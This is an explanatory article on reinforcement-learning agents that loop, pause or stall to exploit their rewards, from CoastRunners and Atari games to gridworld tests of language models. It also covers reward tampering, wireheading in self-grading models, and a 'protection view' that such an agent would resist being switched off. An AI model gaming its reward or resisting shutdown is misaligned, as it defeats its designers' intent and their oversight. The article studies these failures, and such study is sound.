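# Looping, pausing and stalling by reward-exploiting agents in games and simulations

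## The behaviour and the question it raises

Programs that learn or search for high scores in games sometimes end up circling or standing still because that scores better than playing as their designers intended. In the best-known case, the AI company OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) reports that the boat settled in a lagoon, where it outscored human players by circling and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared.

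*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an earlier program that plays old Nintendo games with hardly any built-in knowledge of them. It played Tetris very badly, and just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

Neither program did any damage. Both had found an easy way to keep their numbers up, which raises the question of whether an agent that has found easy reward becomes harmless, however capable it is. These cases might show only that a racing game and a block-stacking game offered the programs nothing else to do. Clark and Amodei called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game", then warned that the same kind of fault can lead to dangerous actions elsewhere.

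### Reinforcement learning in one small game

The boat's program was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that rates the result, and a training algorithm then makes actions followed by high numbers more likely. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use a game small enough to show every part of this process. The *agent*, the program that chooses the moves, walks around a grid containing a diamond, some rocks and a goal area.

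The *state* is a complete description of the game at one moment, here the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamond. An *action* is a single move, and the *action space* is the set of moves the game allows. In this game the agent can only step to a neighbouring cell, pushing along a rock or the diamond if one is there. It cannot pause the game, leave the board or pick up a rock. A Nintendo controller gives a larger action space, because its eight buttons allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations for every frame of video, and its start button pauses the game.

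After each step the agent receives a *reward*, which in this game is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the agent pushes the diamond into the goal area on the fourth. It receives 0 for each of the first three steps and 1 for each of the other seven, so the return is 7. If a rock also enters the goal area on the eighth step, the reward is 0 from then on and the return is 4.

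Training methods usually give later rewards less weight. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay, so that the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the seven rewards in the example are worth about 3.8 instead of 7. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the start of the company's tutorial on the subject, justifies discounting partly by intuition (cash now is better than cash later) and partly by mathematics, since an endless stream of rewards may have no finite sum without a discount. With a discount, a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A loop produces this kind of stream of small rewards, so its value depends heavily on γ.

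A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action in each state, and training is a search for a policy with a high return. But the return determines the agent's choice only when the available actions lead to different returns. Once the single diamond is in the goal, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step whatever it does, as long as it leaves the diamond alone and keeps the rocks out. Pacing in a corner then earns as much as any other route. When several actions tie in this way, OpenAI notes, all of them are optimal and the policy may pick among them at random.

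### Trained agents and programs that search ahead

Murphy's Tetris player works from a short recording of a person playing the game, rather than from training of this kind. The software searches the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to go up during the recording, such as the score or the player's position. It then counts any rise in those values as progress, which gives it a scoring function that nobody wrote by hand.

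The program plays the game in an emulator, a software copy of the console that can save its exact state and return to it later. It keeps 40 possible futures, each a string of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames, or at most about thirteen seconds of play. To choose its button presses for the next ten frames, it tries each candidate, plays the futures out from there, rewinds, and commits to the candidate with the best prospects. It learns a little, since it gives more weight to button sequences that seemed to lead to progress, but it has no policy trained over thousands of rewarded episodes.

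The difference affects what we can learn from each case. The boat circled because circling had earned reward during training. The Tetris pause appeared the first time Murphy ran the program on that game, with settings he had tuned for Super Mario Bros. The pause is therefore evidence about a scoring function and a look-ahead of a few seconds, and we can learn very little from it about the tendencies that reward training leaves in an agent. Still, both programs used a procedure to increase a number that stood in for what people wanted, so it is reasonable to call that number a reward in either case.

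### Exploits, tampering and wireheading

The boat earned its points by hitting targets, and the game's counter added them up correctly. This is a *reward exploit*, a way of getting high reward without doing what the designer wanted and without tampering with the reward mechanism. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of agents that met the letter of an objective but missed its purpose, and they describe another reward exploit in *Specification gaming* (2020). Designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down.

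*Reward tampering* means changing the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward. A second version of the rocks-and-diamonds game makes this possible. Two settings determine the value of a diamond and a rock in the goal, and each setting has its own tile on the board. When the agent steps on one of these tiles, the matching setting flips between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets both to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game begins with these values reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks.

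The board in this version holds one diamond and two rocks. An agent that visits the user and delivers the diamond collects a reward of 1 per step, and one that avoids the user and delivers the two rocks collects 2. An agent that sets both values to +1 and delivers all three objects collects 3, although the result is worth −1 by the designer's intended count. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal reward-maximising agent will do this. The agent still has three objects to push after the tampering.

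The distinction between an exploit and tampering depends on which parts of the environment count as the reward mechanism. The game's mathematical description treats the tile that sets the value of rocks like any other tile, so stepping on it counts as tampering only if somebody has labelled it as part of the reward function. Everitt and colleagues cite a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to raise the score directly, with nothing but ordinary button presses. Designers commonly assume that an agent's actions can't affect its task specification. Krakovna and colleagues accept this assumption for an agent in a sealed simulator but reject it for one that acts in the real world, where the reward function is stored on a computer or the preferences are in somebody's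 head.

*Wireheading* is the oldest of these words and the least settled. It goes back to experiments in which rats could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. Some pressed the button until they died of hunger or thirst, according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety. Applied to software, the word most usefully means getting reward by controlling the reward signal directly instead of doing the task, but its scope varies. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) limits it to rewriting the source code of the reward function, and treats it as one kind of tampering, alongside influencing the users who train a reward model and manipulating the function's inputs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with software demonstrations of reinforcement learning, also includes control of the agent's sensors.

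The meaning of "wireheading" can shift even within one paper. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) define it as manipulating the measurement of reward, and treat it as a subset of "reward hacking", their term for exploiting loopholes in a reward function. But they also write that it occurs whenever agents raise the reward without getting better at the intended task, a description that would include the boat. They want the narrower sense because a better-written reward can fix an exploit, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent has no control over the reward signal.

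Their experiment shows that wireheading can arise in a simple setup. They had two small language models grade their own answers and used the grade as the reward. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. The model wireheaded without rewriting code or otherwise tampering, because the experimenters had put the reward within its action space from the start.

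Africa and Ting also prove the corresponding result for an ideal agent. If an easy action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest work gives at most a smaller amount r, then the agent gives up at least 1 − r in reward on each step of honest work, and the best policy takes the easy action every time. The proof assumes that the easy action is available in every state, so nobody can take it away.

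### Looping, pausing and stalling

The motionless and repetitive cases are of three kinds. *Looping* is repeating a cycle of actions that keeps yielding reward, as the boat did with its three targets. *Pausing* is halting the game or simulation, as in Tetris. *Stalling* is staying in a safe state while the game runs on, to avoid a loss or to keep collecting a small reward. Murphy observes, for example, that Mario can keep out of danger for a long time by waiting at the start of the game until the clock runs out.

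The word "idle" fits these cases only loosely. The boat was active, since it had to time its turns to reach each target just as it came back, and it looked inactive only to someone who cared about the finishing line. Mario does nothing at the start of the level, but the clock keeps running and will eventually end the game. Pausing stops the clock too, along with every danger in the game. A pause can also be temporary. In Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, Murphy's program paused for about a thousand frames when its prospects looked bad, then resumed once it found a promising future and quickly killed three monsters.

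### What an agent does once its reward is secure

Two expectations about such agents run through the literature, and AISafety.info sets them side by side. An AI that gained access to its own reward and set it to the maximum might simply stop doing anything, which could be benign. Or, if it were powerful, it might act to make sure that nobody stopped it. (Some researchers doubt that an AI would wirehead itself in the first place. They include proponents of shard theory, an account of how training forms an agent's values.)

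The *idle view* is the claim that an agent that has secured its reward is harmless because it stops doing anything of consequence. On this view, the agent stops because it cannot raise its reward any further. Its builders lose the work they wanted from it, but they can switch it off and try again.

The *protection view* is the claim that such an agent would keep acting, to guard its reward against interruption. The return includes future rewards, so the agent would lose reward if someone repaired the flaw or switched the agent off. Preventing that would be an instrumental goal in Everitt and colleagues' sense, meaning something the agent can bring about that in turn increases its reward.

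## Why a boat circled for points instead of finishing the race

### The CoastRunners experiment

The boat was trained on Universe, a software platform that OpenAI released in December 2016. An agent on Universe plays a game much as a person does, receiving the pixels on the screen and sending back key presses and mouse movements. The first release included a thousand Flash browser games, a hundred of which came with a reward. The announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), explains that Flash games store their results in too many different ways for outside software to look them up in memory. OpenAI's engineers therefore built a neural network to read the score off the screen, and used that score as the reward.

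In their post for OpenAI, Clark and Amodei explain that the company put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark of racing games on the assumption that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Scores are easy to obtain and in many games are a fair measure of good play, but CoastRunners gave points only for targets, so the trained agent circled in a lagoon instead of racing. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. Its score was still on average 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally. Clark and Amodei mention no loss of points for fires or collisions, and if there was none, training would have done little to discourage them.

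Clark and Amodei's short post leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge how typical the result was. It doesn't give the training algorithm, the discount factor, the episode length, the number of training runs, or how many of those runs ended in the lagoon. Without the episode length, the 20 percent is also hard to interpret, because a circling boat keeps scoring after a finished boat has stopped. The case is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a loop like this one, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

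Later accounts have changed some of the details. Clark returned to the boat nine years later in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) and described a single high-score barrel in the centre of the course instead of three targets in a lagoon. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a research paper on how to add extra rewards safely, is even less accurate. It describes the agent as cheating the racetrack "by repeatedly crashing into obstacles", although the points came from the targets and the crashes were a side effect.

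Clark also recalls Amodei's reaction at the time: "I love this boat", because it "explains the safety problem". Clark argues that the boat is no different from a language model trained on a confusing reward for being helpful. The comparison is fair for the rewards, since both stand in for something harder to measure. But it gives no reason to expect a language model to loop as the boat did, because the boat's loop also depended on targets that kept reappearing.

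### When a loop is worth more than the finish

Simple arithmetic shows when an agent does better by looping. Suppose it can earn r points every k steps by going round a loop for as long as it likes. Alternatively, it can head for a finish that is n steps away, pays a single bonus B and ends the episode. The first lap of the loop pays after k steps, the second after 2k steps, and so on. With discount factor γ, the loop's return is

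rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + … = rγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ)

The finish is worth γⁿB. Finishing is therefore the better choice only if

B > rγᵏ/(γⁿ(1 − γᵏ))

Suppose the loop gives 3 points every 10 steps, one for each target, and the finish is 50 steps away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 28.4, and the bonus must exceed about 47 for finishing to be worth more. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth only about 1.6, but the bonus must exceed about 312. The table adds three more discount factors.

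| Discount factor γ | Value of the loop | Weight of a reward 50 steps away | Bonus needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.005 | 312 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.077 | 58 |
| 0.98 | 13.4 | 0.364 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 28.4 | 0.605 | 47 |
| 0.999 | 298 | 0.951 | 314 |

The top row shows the effect of short-sightedness. At γ = 0.9, a reward 10 steps away keeps about 35 percent of its weight, while a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5 percent. The loop also loses most of its value, since distant laps add very little, but its first lap brings an early reward that accounts for about 1.05 of the remaining 1.6. The finish has no early reward, so discounting reduces its value much more.

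In the bottom row, more surprisingly, a very patient agent also needs a huge bonus before it will finish. At γ = 0.999 the finish keeps 95 percent of its weight, but hundreds of future laps now count as well. In this example the necessary bonus is smallest at a γ of about 0.98. It rises at lower values because the loop's rewards come sooner than the finish, and at higher values because the agent gives more weight to the endless laps ahead.

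A time limit changes the patient agent's choice. Suppose the episode lasts 500 steps and there is no discounting. Looping to the end earns 150 points, from 50 laps at 3 points each. Looping for 450 steps and using the last 50 to reach the finish earns 135 + B, which is better whenever B is more than 15. Without a time limit, an agent that prefers looping never switches to finishing, because each lap returns it to the same two options with the same values.

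The discount factor γ applies per step, so the weight given to a distant reward depends on how long each step lasts. Universe could deliver 60 frames a second. If an agent makes a decision on every frame and γ is 0.99, a finish one minute away is 3,600 steps off, and its reward is weighted by less than a trillionth. At five decisions a second, the same finish is 300 steps off and the weight is about 0.05. OpenAI generally ran its agents for another Universe game, slither.io, at five frames a second because the algorithms of the time "struggle with dependencies over many timesteps". The boat post doesn't give the figures needed to do the same calculation for CoastRunners.

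The real race favored looping even more than the example does, because finishing earned no points. A boat that raced to the end could score only from the limited number of targets along the normal route. Giving later rewards more weight by raising γ would not have helped, because as γ approaches 1, the value of a fixed number of targets approaches their plain total, while the value of an endless loop grows without limit.

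### Judging rewards one step at a time

Hitting a target in CoastRunners is better than missing it, so a designer who looks at one moment at a time will find nothing wrong with the score. The problem appears only when the rewards are added up. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested whether experts make this kind of mistake in their 2023 paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty.

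The reward in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst seems sensible, because it has to drink before it can eat, but the reward for being hungry and not thirsty must be lower than the reward for being fed. Otherwise, the best policy is to walk to the water and drink forever, which is a loop of one action. Booth and colleagues considered this mistake so obvious that they removed all rewards with this flaw before running their computer experiments.

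Even in this small game, 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. They typically rated how good each situation was relative to the others, but the algorithm adds up discounted rewards over time. In the computer experiments, some rewards that worked well at one discount factor worked badly at another. The loop arithmetic is one reason to expect this, but changing γ can also affect how quickly an agent learns.

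### A bicycle and a soccer robot

The targets in CoastRunners were part of a commercial game, but designers often add small rewards like these themselves to guide an agent's learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. An agent that starts out acting at random, for example, will almost never ride a bicycle to a distant goal, so a reward given only at the goal teaches it very little. An early paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), took the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology and used it to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away.

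With one version of the extra reward, the agent rode in circles because moving towards the goal earned a reward while moving away carried no penalty. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such an agent can repeatedly collect rewards for "making progress" without ever reaching the goal.

Suppose the agent gets 1 point for every metre it rides closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for riding away from it. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. Riding in a circle 20 metres across earns about 20 points per lap, because each lap brings the bicycle about 20 metres closer before taking it back. After about 50 laps the agent has earned as much as it would have by reaching the goal, and each further lap adds more.

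Discounting future rewards more heavily would make this loop less attractive to the agent. The lap is about 63 metres long and earns 20 points, or roughly a third of a point per metre. Riding straight earns a full point per metre, about three times as much, until the route ends. The boat's loop gave rewards sooner than finishing the race did, but here the early rewards come on the way to the goal, and the loop earns more only because the agent can repeat it endlessly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* repeats the common description of the bicycle as earning "infinite reward", which holds only when the agent doesn't discount.

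Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a different explanation for the bicycle agent's circles. The extra reward is for balancing, and the agent may keep circling because a turn towards the goal risks a fall. Any way of staying upright would then earn the same reward, and circling would just be a safe one. That is closer to stalling than to looping. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a steady circle is also a physically stable way to ride a bicycle. The explanation based on progress is more common, and it is the only one of the two in which the circling itself produces the reward.

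The soccer case comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* retells it, a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents the same loop as a hypothetical in which the agent alternates between touching the ball and not touching it.

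A loop this short is hard to beat. If each touch earns 1 point and the robot manages one every two steps, the loop is worth about 49 points with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A goal that takes 100 steps to score would have to give more than 134 points to be worth more.

### Extra rewards that cannot pay for a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell also found a way to add rewards without creating such loops. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. When the agent moves from state s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

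F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Take a loop through three states, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and back to s₀, and leave out discounting for the moment. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the lap earns nothing, and the same is true of a loop of any length. On the way out, the circling bicycle would now lose the 20 points it gained on the way in.

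With discounting, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), whose last term cancels the first term of the step before. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent goes on forever and the potentials stay within some limit, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). An episode that ends at the goal gives the same total if the goal has a potential of zero. The extra rewards add the same amount to every policy's total from a given starting state, so they don't change which policies are best.

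A common summary of this result, given in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011), is that no cycle through a sequence of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. With discounting, this is literally true only if the potentials are not negative. Suppose an agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10, and γ is 0.9. Each step gives it 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point for doing nothing. But the discounted total is 10, exactly what the agent would collect in extra rewards by going to the goal, so standing still gives it no advantage over finishing.

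Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much return the agent can expect after each action. According to the same paper, an agent that receives potential-based rewards learns in the same way as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its estimates. The potentials are therefore a hint about where to look, and experience can correct a bad hint. The soccer robot, by contrast, kept getting its reward for touching the ball however much experience it gathered.

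A designer could rewrite the boat's points as a potential-based reward, with the potential equal to the number of lagoon targets currently down. Each hit would then add a point, and each target that came back would subtract one. Without discounting, the boat would gain and lose three points on each lap. This would remove the reason to circle, but it would give the agent no reason to race. Potential-based rewards don't change which behaviour is best under the original reward, and CoastRunners had no reward for finishing.

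The agent's only reward was points for targets, and it received none for finishing quickly. This complicates a well-known explanation of the case by Krakovna and colleagues, who describe the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy from racing to circling. Their description is accurate if the original reward is taken to be the one the designers had in mind, for finishing quickly. To fix the reward the agent actually received, the designers would have had to start by adding one for completing the course.

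Keeping the best policy unchanged also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within safety rules, compares two potential-based schemes in a small grid game. One slightly destabilised learning, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. The other made learning more stable and led to the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that, on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping but was much less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards.

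In their OpenAI post, Clark and Amodei suggested three ways to avoid writing the boat's reward by hand. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its episodes. They thought a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling, though they report no test of this. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer what usually counts as success. But they warned that if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, the agent might conclude that it is also minor in a setting where it is dangerous.

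### The work of staying in the loop

The boat had to keep steering and timing its hits to earn points, just as the bicycle had to stay upright and the soccer robot had to keep moving. In all three cases, an agent that went idle would have stopped earning reward.

In the invented example with γ = 0.99, the remaining laps are worth 28.4 at the start of both the first lap and the hundredth, because the agent is in the same position with the same future ahead of it. A loop like the boat's therefore has no point where the agent's reward is secure and further action gains it nothing, although the idle view assumes that an agent can reach one.

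The agent would lose that same amount if it were interrupted on any lap. The boat could only steer around a simulated course, so its circling can't show whether an agent with more options would have tried to prevent an interruption, as the protection view predicts.

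## Loops in gridworlds and Atari games

### A boat race on eight cells

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt the scoring problem of CoastRunners in a world small enough for someone to work out the value of every move, which the full game is too large to allow. The track in this version, called Boat Race, is a square ring of eight cells around a block of wall. The four corner cells are plain, and each of the four cells between them has an arrow pointing clockwise. On every step the agent moves up, down, left or right and loses 1 point. If it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, it also earns 3 points. These points are the only positive reward, according to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which reuses the track. An episode lasts 100 steps.

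Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to complete laps as fast as possible. They measured this as the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves, a score the agent never receives.

A full lap takes 8 steps and passes 4 arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per step. The agent can also back off an arrow cell and step onto it again. That takes 2 steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, the same 0.5 per step.

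Sailing laps and stepping back and forth earn exactly the same reward, whatever the discount rate. Corners and arrows alternate around the ring, so an agent that sails laps from a corner receives rewards of 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. An agent that steps back and forth between that corner and the next arrow receives the same rewards in the same order. Over 100 steps, each agent earns 50 points, but the hidden score is 100 for laps and 0 for stepping back and forth.

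Looping in CoastRunners earned more reward than racing, so a good learner had a reason to prefer it. In Boat Race the two behaviours earn equal reward, so the one a good learner settles on probably depends on which it finds first. The short loop is easier to find because it requires the right move in only two cells instead of eight.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward by stepping back and forth on the track instead of completing the race. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of runs, so the result describes successful training, which took a good deal of tuning. They also concede that the test can look unfair, and ask how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth isn't an equally valid way to earn the reward.

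"AI Safety Gridworlds" attributes the problem to a reward that is not potential-based. But a potential based on the agent's position would not produce laps either, because its rewards cancel out over a full lap just as they do over the two-step loop. To encourage laps, the designer needs a reward that counts them, as the hidden score does.

### Language models on the same track

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025, without training them on the task. Each model played 100 episodes of Boat Race over five random seeds, with 50 steps per episode. The prompt showed the grid as characters and gave the model its own symbol, its four possible moves, and its observations and actions from the last four steps. It did not mention a goal or reward. Çağatan and Zhao wanted the models to explore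 the grid as a new place rather than recognise the test and imitate safe behaviour.

The table sets their results beside the scores of two flawless players, which follow from the arithmetic above.

| Player | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Flawless stepping back and forth (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
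| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |

The maximum reward of about 50 that Çağatan and Zhao give applies to the original 100 steps. In 50 steps, no policy can earn more than 25, because no two arrow cells are next to each other. Qwen3-235B-Thinking therefore came close to the maximum on both measures by sailing laps, although nobody had asked it to.

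In an episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, GPT-5-mini moved between the same two cells from step 36 onwards, stepping onto an arrow and back off it. It wrote in its reasoning at steps 39 and 40 that it had been oscillating, but it carried on. They call this an exploit loop and a stable tendency of the model.

The scores don't fit the description of a reward exploit well, because an exploit earns high reward. GPT-5-mini earned less than half as much as the model that sailed laps, and far less than the 25 points available from a clean two-cell loop. The prompt didn't show it any reward, so it had no way to find out that the loop earned points.

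An agent on this track can also fall into a rewarded loop by accident. Any two neighbouring cells are a corner and an arrow. Stepping back and forth between them earns half a point per step if the corner comes before the arrow in the clockwise direction, and loses a point per step if it comes after. A model that oscillates aimlessly will therefore look like a reward hacker about half the time. GPT-5-mini did better than that, with an average reward corresponding to about 20 rewarded entries per episode out of a possible 25, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct managed about 10 each. But the arrows are a visible hint about which way to go, and following them some of the time would have the same effect.

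Two further tests also point to a lack of competence. GPT-5-mini's hidden score rose from 12.66 to 21.2 when its reasoning effort was set to high. Çağatan and Zhao call these results comparable, although the second is two-thirds higher. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, both its scores rose, the reward by nearly 27 points. Without that instruction it had lost 20 points per episode, so it wasn't exploiting the reward, although they describe its behaviour as a clear exploit. Even with the instruction, it did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without one. They reasonably take this as evidence that an unclear task does not explain the gap, but a difference in ability explains it at least as well as a tendency to pursue reward.

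### The same loop after training

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward. They had each model play four episodes from the same start, and used an algorithm called GRPO to make the moves from the episodes with higher rewards more likely. Before training, all four models did badly, with average rewards between about −24 and −36 and equally poor hidden scores.

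After training, models of every size stepped back and forth on a single arrow. The two largest earned a reward of about 22, while their hidden scores ended near 0. These numbers nearly match the values calculated for flawless stepping back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the 14-billion-parameter run before it had fully converged. The behavior counts as an exploit because the trained models collected almost all the available reward without making progress around the track.

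Çağatan and Zhao explain the result as a failure of exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarded move at once, training reinforces it, and they never try a full lap. This plausibly explains why the loop came first, but it also suggests that a model that did try a full lap would have switched. A model would have no reason to switch, because laps and dithering earn equal reward in training. Çağatan and Zhao describe completing laps as the globally optimal policy, which is true only under the hidden score.

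Helping a model explore won't reliably fix Boat Race, because discovering laps would only give the model a second way to earn 25 points. Çağatan and Zhao tried adding a bonus for varied output, but a small bonus made no difference, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent.

### A Q*bert loop worth nearly a million points

The Atari games used in this research come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 60 games from the 1970s and 1980s in which the reward is the change in the game's score. Agents have fallen into loops in several of them. Some loops earned more than anything else the agent could do, but in others the agent could have earned more by leaving and had not learned how. The two cases look alike on the screen, but comparing the loop's score with the scores from other ways of playing distinguishes them.

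Q*bert has the clearest example of a rewarding loop. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colours, and moves to the next round once all of them have changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on the game using an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. The algorithm makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, runs each copy through one game, and then shifts the network towards the 50 copies with the highest scores. It compares total scores for whole games, without a discount factor.

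One agent completed the first round and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second round, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not identify why. The platforms began to blink and the agent quickly gained points, reaching nearly a million before the time limit. This may not strictly be a loop, since nobody has described a fixed cycle of moves, but the agent stayed in the same round and kept scoring points.

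The agent could not set off the bug reliably, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. If the other eight games came close to a million points each, the average would be about 260,000, which fits the 263,242 that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report for their best Q*bert run. Their two other runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and the best run of a rival evolution strategy averaged 12,775. The bug earned many times more points than any other behaviour these methods found, but the low averages of the other two runs show that it was rare.

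A second Q*bert agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could repeat the loop over and over.

The loop depends on that exchange, because if an enemy were worth fewer points, the agent would eventually run out of lives. In CoastRunners, the respawning targets similarly restored what the boat used up on each lap. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't link this loop to a particular score, so it isn't clear whether it scored higher than completing levels or was only the best strategy that one run had found.

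A related strategy appeared in Alien. The agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where enemies appear, and collected points by killing each new one. It could not tell when the invincibility had run out, so it did not anticipate the end of this source of reward.

### Easy points and early habits

In two other games tested by the same researchers, most runs settled into poor strategies. In Seaquest, the agent took its submarine to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right, sometimes hitting an enemy. It did not respond as its oxygen ran out, and soon died. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent kept its car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever it hit a rival.

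Chrabaszcz and colleagues call these strategies *local optima*, meaning policies that any small change makes worse, although a very different policy would be better. For example, a submarine that comes up for air halfway through its shooting loses some points if it has not yet learned to use the extra time. The evolution strategy tries only slightly altered copies of the network, so it has trouble getting from one good policy to another when everything in between scores badly. One of their Seaquest runs averaged 2,850 points and another 947, so at least the weaker run missed points that the same method could reach.

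Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found loops of this kind while testing Rainbow and an improved version of it on 61 games. In Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the player changes level, the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out and did not reach a good score. They report very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Across the 58 games with a registered human record, which exclude Elevator Action, the improved agent's median result was about 3 percent of the way from random play to the record.

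These loops earned low scores, but the agents were not trained on the game's score. As was common at the time, the training procedure limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that one set of parameters would work for games with very different scoring. Toromanoff and colleagues show the effect in Bowling, where ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300 points, which the procedure reduces to 1. The agent received more reward in training if it avoided strikes and knocked the pins down one by one.

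Capping rewards can also make a poor loop the best policy. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and collect a bonus of 1 point every 50 decisions, or travel for 100 decisions to a level where bonuses come just as often but are worth 10 points each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying is worth 1.5 and leaving is worth 5.6, so the agent should leave. If training caps each reward at 1, leaving is worth only 0.56 and the agent should stay. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect something similar in Kangaroo, where the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. They attribute this mainly to weak exploration, made worse by the capped rewards.

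So a loop that fails by the game's score can succeed by the reward used in training. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who did not cut rewards down, noticed the opposite bias. Their Space Invaders agent hit the mother ship, a large prize that occasionally crosses the top of the screen, with perfect accuracy. They remark that agents trained this way sometimes neglect the main objective to pursue big rewards.

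### Time limits and the score of a loop

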